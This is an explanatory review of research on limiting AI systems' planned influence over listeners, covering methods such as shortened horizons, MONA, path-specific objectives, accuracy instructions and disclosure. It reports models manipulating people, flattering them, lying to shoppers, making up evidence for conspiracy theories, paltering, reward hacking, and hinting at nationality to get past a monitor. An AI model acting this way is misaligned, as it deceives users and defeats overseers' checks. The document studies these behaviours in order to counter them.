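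Intention can also be very hard to detect from outside. Jiang and colleagues asked two people to judge whether a company's hidden goal lay behind a chatbot's recommendation. When the chatbot had instructions to conceal the goal, one judge was right 56% of the time and the other 66%, on a sample of 50 replies where guessing would score about 50%. Software trained to detect exploitation, rather than the intention behind it, did just as well on these replies as on others. A victim or regulator who had to prove intention would therefore often fail even when the exploitation was visible in the chatbot's replies.

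Developers can instead look for an incentive to change the listener, called an *influence incentive*. They can often find one by examining the reward and the training data, before anyone has been harmed. But Carroll and colleagues point out that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on it, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages, without any reward for influencing its user.

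Listeners can also want a system to have an incentive to influence them. A tutoring program that chooses maths exercises to improve a pupil's results is rewarded for changing what the pupil believes, and it would be useless otherwise. So an influence incentive is a good reason to inspect a system, even if nobody can establish intention, but whether the system manipulates people depends on how it changes their minds. An inspector could check whether the tutor's pupils can now solve the problems or have only become more confident that they can.

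## Ways to limit an AI's planned influence

A developer who finds an influence incentive can change the reward, restrict what the AI says, or tell listeners what it is trying to do. Each measure acts on a different part of the interaction cycle, so each still leaves the AI some ways to influence the listener.

### Shortening the horizon

Rewarding an AI over a shorter horizon can limit its planned influence. The joke-telling machine opened with a mild joke to relax the listener because its reward covered the laughs from two jokes. If the reward covers only the next laugh, the machine teases straight away. A short horizon also protects Bob, because turning him into a conspiracy theorist increases the AI's reward only from the third step onward.

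Carroll and colleagues, who devised Bob's case, give two reasons why a short horizon can help. Some kinds of influence take more steps than the system is trained over, so it never carries them out and can't learn that they raise its reward. Other kinds fit within the horizon but lower reward at first, and the system has too little time to make up the loss. The researchers also consider a listener whose ratings can change once and never change back. If the average rating after the change is higher than the best average available without it, they prove that a system that maximises the ratings the listener gives at each moment will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

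But some influence wins approval now and loses it later, and an AI with a short planning horizon ignores the later loss. In an invented example, an undeserved compliment wins approval with probability 0.9, but the listener then trusts the AI less and approves of its next remark with probability only 0.4. Honest comments win approval with probability 0.7 each time. An AI that plans for one remark will flatter, while one that plans for two will be honest, because two honest comments win 1.4 approvals on average and starting with flattery wins 1.3. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but lowers users' opinion of later recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

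A longer horizon doesn't reliably stop a system from gaming its reward either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model on whole conversations with simulated users. The model's reward kept rising, but its score on a separate test, MindEval, improved at first and then fell. The model used some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once.

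### Judging a remark before or after its results

A short horizon also makes a system less capable, because good plans often begin with a step that earns little. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep some of those plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system maximises only what it earns for the present step, but an overseer adds a judgement of how useful that step will be later:

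ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

An experienced comedian acting as overseer might approve of the mild joke because it will probably relax the listener. The machine could then learn to open with it, but it would have no incentive to learn a routine whose benefits the comedian couldn't foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks in which an early step can corrupt a later one. In one task, a Gemini model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers built the data so that using the applicant's nationality would raise the reward, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical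 figures. When trained with MONA under the same monitor and rewards, the model didn't learn to do this.

The overseer has to judge each step without seeing its results. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed model went on to decide, the hints about nationality returned. In a conversation, the overseer therefore can't use the listener's later reactions as the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, and they say that MONA can't fix sycophancy, which takes only a single reply. They didn't test MONA on a listener whose mind could change. They don't recommend it for current systems, because it can reduce performance and they consider today's risks limited.

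A nearly opposite remedy is to collect the rating after the consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, until on average they would have been better off buying nothing. One model trained on these ratings told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the sets had that resolution, when none did. When the shoppers saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the trained model told the customer that no set met the requirement.

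This remedy works when the AI has misled somebody about what will happen. The shopper still wants an 8K television at the end and can tell that they didn't get one. If the AI had talked the shopper out of caring about resolution, a late rating could be high only because the AI had changed what the shopper wanted, just as Bob, once influenced, approves of his own conversion.

### Leaving the listener's mind out of the score

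Another approach keeps the long horizon but removes one way for the AI to get a high score, which is changing the listener's mood. In a causal diagram of the remark, the mood and the laughs, one arrow runs directly from the remark to the laughs, because the joke itself can be funny. A second arrow runs from the remark to the mood, and a third from the mood to the laughs. The AI has an incentive to control the mood because changing it can produce more laughs.

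Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting the second arrow when calculating the reward. The remark still affects the mood in reality, but the AI gets no credit for that effect. Their *path-specific objective* is:

score(a) = expected reward if the AI says a, but the mood develops as it would have after a default remark

Suppose the default is silence, which leaves the listener's mood unchanged. The AI then plans as if neither joke affected mood, so it gets no credit for improving the mood and no penalty for spoiling it. As calculated earlier, it expects 1.15 laughs if it opens with the teasing joke and 1.02 if it opens with the mild one, so it opens with the teasing joke. It no longer relaxes people in order to get more laughs. But the teasing joke still puts some people on their guard, and the probability that the listener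 is at ease falls from 0.6 to 0.42.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

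Farquhar, Carey and Everitt recommend path-specific objectives for parts of the world they call *delicate*, which are easy to harm deliberately and for which a good outcome is hard to define. Political beliefs are one possible example. The method also requires that a system is unlikely to damage the delicate part by accident when it isn't trying to change it. The researchers simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. A path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

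The alternative is to penalise unwanted change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) scored recommendations by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. The penalised system maximised the sum of the three scores, so recommendations that only a changed user would like scored lower. The table gives results for simulated users.

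| Preferences used for scoring | One-step system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty scored highest by users' final preferences and lowest by their initial ones. Shortening its horizon reduced this problem. The penalty reduced it much further, but lowered the score by current preferences by about 30%. The penalised system did better on the other two measures partly because it was trained to maximise them. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would learn to shift preferences, which some real systems may not do.

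### Who chooses the baseline

Both methods need a *baseline*, an account of how the listener would have changed without the AI's influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trustworthy default system, using a rule for how people normally change, or assuming the listener doesn't change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call their use of initial preferences "very crude", and they don't want a system that actively keeps people's tastes fixed. Their random recommender is a rough substitute for having no recommender.

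"No influence" is harder to define for a chatbot. Without the chatbot, a lonely user might have phoned a friend, watched television or talked to a competitor's chatbot, and each would have changed them differently. If a company used last year's version of its chatbot as the baseline, any dependence that version caused would count as normal.

In both proposals, the designers choose the baseline and which parts of a person's mind to protect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the second choice a complicated ethical decision. The listener could make these choices instead, but if the AI asked Bob after he had adopted his conspiracy theories, he might choose them as the baseline.

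Designers can't tell from experiments alone how much of an effect over several steps passed through the listener's mind, so they need a simulated listener or further assumptions. If the simulated listener agrees too readily, the penalty will be wrong.

### Telling the AI to be accurate

Developers can also restrict what the AI may say without changing its objective. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and the table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

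| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. The researchers also tested an instruction to be accurate on 818 people. It cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, and the AI remained about as good at arguing against them.

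Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory. Often the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect.

Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, an AI can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out the ordinary explanation. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting the theory under the accuracy instruction still raised belief by about 5 points.

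This fits the earlier simulations, in which a sycophantic bot that reported only facts still led listeners into false certainty. Nobody tested this here, but the accuracy instruction may also work less well over months than in one conversation, because an AI with more time can find more true but misleading facts.

A company that wants to mislead people will leave the instruction out, so a safeguard against that company has to be in the model itself. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, but three of the four developers hadn't.

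Accuracy rules also don't cover pressure that doesn't rely on factual claims, such as "I'd miss you if you left." *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns, reports that instructions to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy tended to reduce the most serious manipulation. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a goal, such as steering the user to one option or making them more dependent, it shifted towards emotional control.

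### Telling the listener what the AI is trying to do

A warning doesn't change what the AI says, but it may change how the listener responds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy. One group got no notice, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim.

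| Notice | Average change in attitude, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing new from the label. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of the group with no label falsely remembered seeing one. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice.

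The result is strong evidence that knowing a chatbot's aim matters more than knowing it is an AI. It doesn't show which part of the notice worked. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose would put most people on their guard, and a plain statement such as "this chatbot supports the policy" might have less effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to such notices. The notice may have weakened the chatbot's good arguments along with its bad ones. The study can't rule this out because it measured only how far people's views moved, not whether the change was justified.

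When an AI's influence comes from training, there may be no instruction to disclose. Nobody told GPT-4o to flatter its users in April 2025. OpenAI could have disclosed that it was rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, but users would have had to work out for themselves how that might affect its replies.

### Letting people see and correct the AI's picture of them

An AI that plans around a listener's mind needs some picture of that mind, and designers could show that picture to the listener. Chen, Wu and colleagues built an early version for the chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained probes to read the model's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, and displayed the results beside the chat. Users could also override an estimate. In one test, the researchers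 set the user's social class to low and asked about travel to Hawaii. The chatbot had earlier suggested both direct and connecting flights, but now claimed there were no direct ones.

The 19 people who tried the dashboard, mostly students and researchers, felt more in control, and it helped them notice biased answers. But it displayed only demographics, and a listener worried about manipulation would also want to know whether the AI had inferred that they were lonely, gullible or close to agreeing. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror that would come closer to showing this. It would let people inspect and change what a model has inferred about their goals, emotional cues and habits.

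Existing products give users limited control over what a chatbot infers about them. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people can read and delete the memories that chatbots store about them, but an inference goes beyond anything the user said. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), people struggled to manage information that the system had inferred.

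Other displays show the chatbot's tendencies instead of its view of the user. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that 246 participants were poor at judging a model's internal behaviour scores unaided, and that seeing such scores during a conversation improved their judgement. A user who sees the sycophancy score rise might discount the next compliment. But in *Neural Transparency* (2025), where people designed their own chatbots, a similar display raised their trust but did not change their behaviour in the way the researchers had expected. That is a poor result for a safeguard, since people who trust a system more may check it less.

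Correcting the AI's picture of a listener can also make the listener easier to manipulate. If a listener changes "not interested" to "interested but short of money", a helpful assistant can suggest something cheaper, but a manipulative one can use the same information to choose how to pressure them.

### Measuring changes in belief

A developer can check for influence by asking people what they believe before and after they talk with the AI. Software that looks for manipulative language is a poor substitute. *The Hidden Puppet Master* compared several such detectors' scores with changes in the beliefs of 1,035 people who had asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Most of the scores had almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed, and the best one, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models' predictions tracked the changes better, though they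 were often far off for individuals.

Developers could test each new version on volunteers and use model predictions to decide which conversations to examine first. The tests should include people who use the AI for months, because the study measured beliefs only right after one conversation.

A change in belief also isn't necessarily harmful. A good geography lesson and a conspiracy theory could both shift somebody's belief by 20 points, so the test has to record whether the new belief is true or, where truth doesn't settle the matter, whether the person still endorses the change after learning how it came about. If developers trained an AI to keep measured changes small, it might learn to avoid correcting people's mistakes.

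### Rules on disclosure and manipulation

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but it may still help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person.

The researchers prefer the approach of the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots. A similar rule for persuasive AI would have to be binding and open to audit, because otherwise a company could mislead people about its aims.

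The AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which makes the ban hard to apply to gradual influence. Suppose a companion chatbot makes a user slightly less willing to see friends each week. No single reply does significant harm, and after a year the user may defend the arrangement. A regulator would need records of the whole year and an estimate of how the user's friendships would have gone without the chatbot. This estimate raises the same baseline problem that designers face, except that a court would choose the baseline.

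### Lessons, therapy and jokes

Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to use a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot, so a workable limit has to allow such influence.

A one-reply horizon would discourage the physics teacher from asking a question that she expects her class to get wrong, because the benefit comes later. MONA would allow the question if an experienced teacher approved it in advance. A path-specific objective could also allow it if the designers treated the pupils' beliefs about falling objects as something the AI may try to change and protected other beliefs, such as religious ones.

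Acceptable influence is harder to separate from manipulation in therapy. A client who wants to quit smoking needs the therapist to change their motivation, which a manipulator would also try to do. Penalizing shifts in preferences would penalize the client's progress unless the baseline included the change they had asked for. The client could set that goal at the start, but would need a way to revise it later.

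A strict ban on false statements would rule out jokes like John's "There's an albatross!", which is false and depends on Sally knowing that. Costello and colleagues' instruction would allow the joke because it covers only the arguments an AI uses to persuade.

Of the ways to limit planned influence, disclosing the aim interferes least with teaching, therapy and comedy. A teacher can explain afterwards why she asked a misleading question, and a therapist can tell a client at the outset that the questions are meant to bring out the client's own reasons for quitting. A comedian has to hide the punchline, but the audience already knows that the aim is to make them laugh. Disclosure would interfere more with flattery, because a poet would take less pleasure in praise from a chatbot that admitted to praising every poem to raise its ratings.
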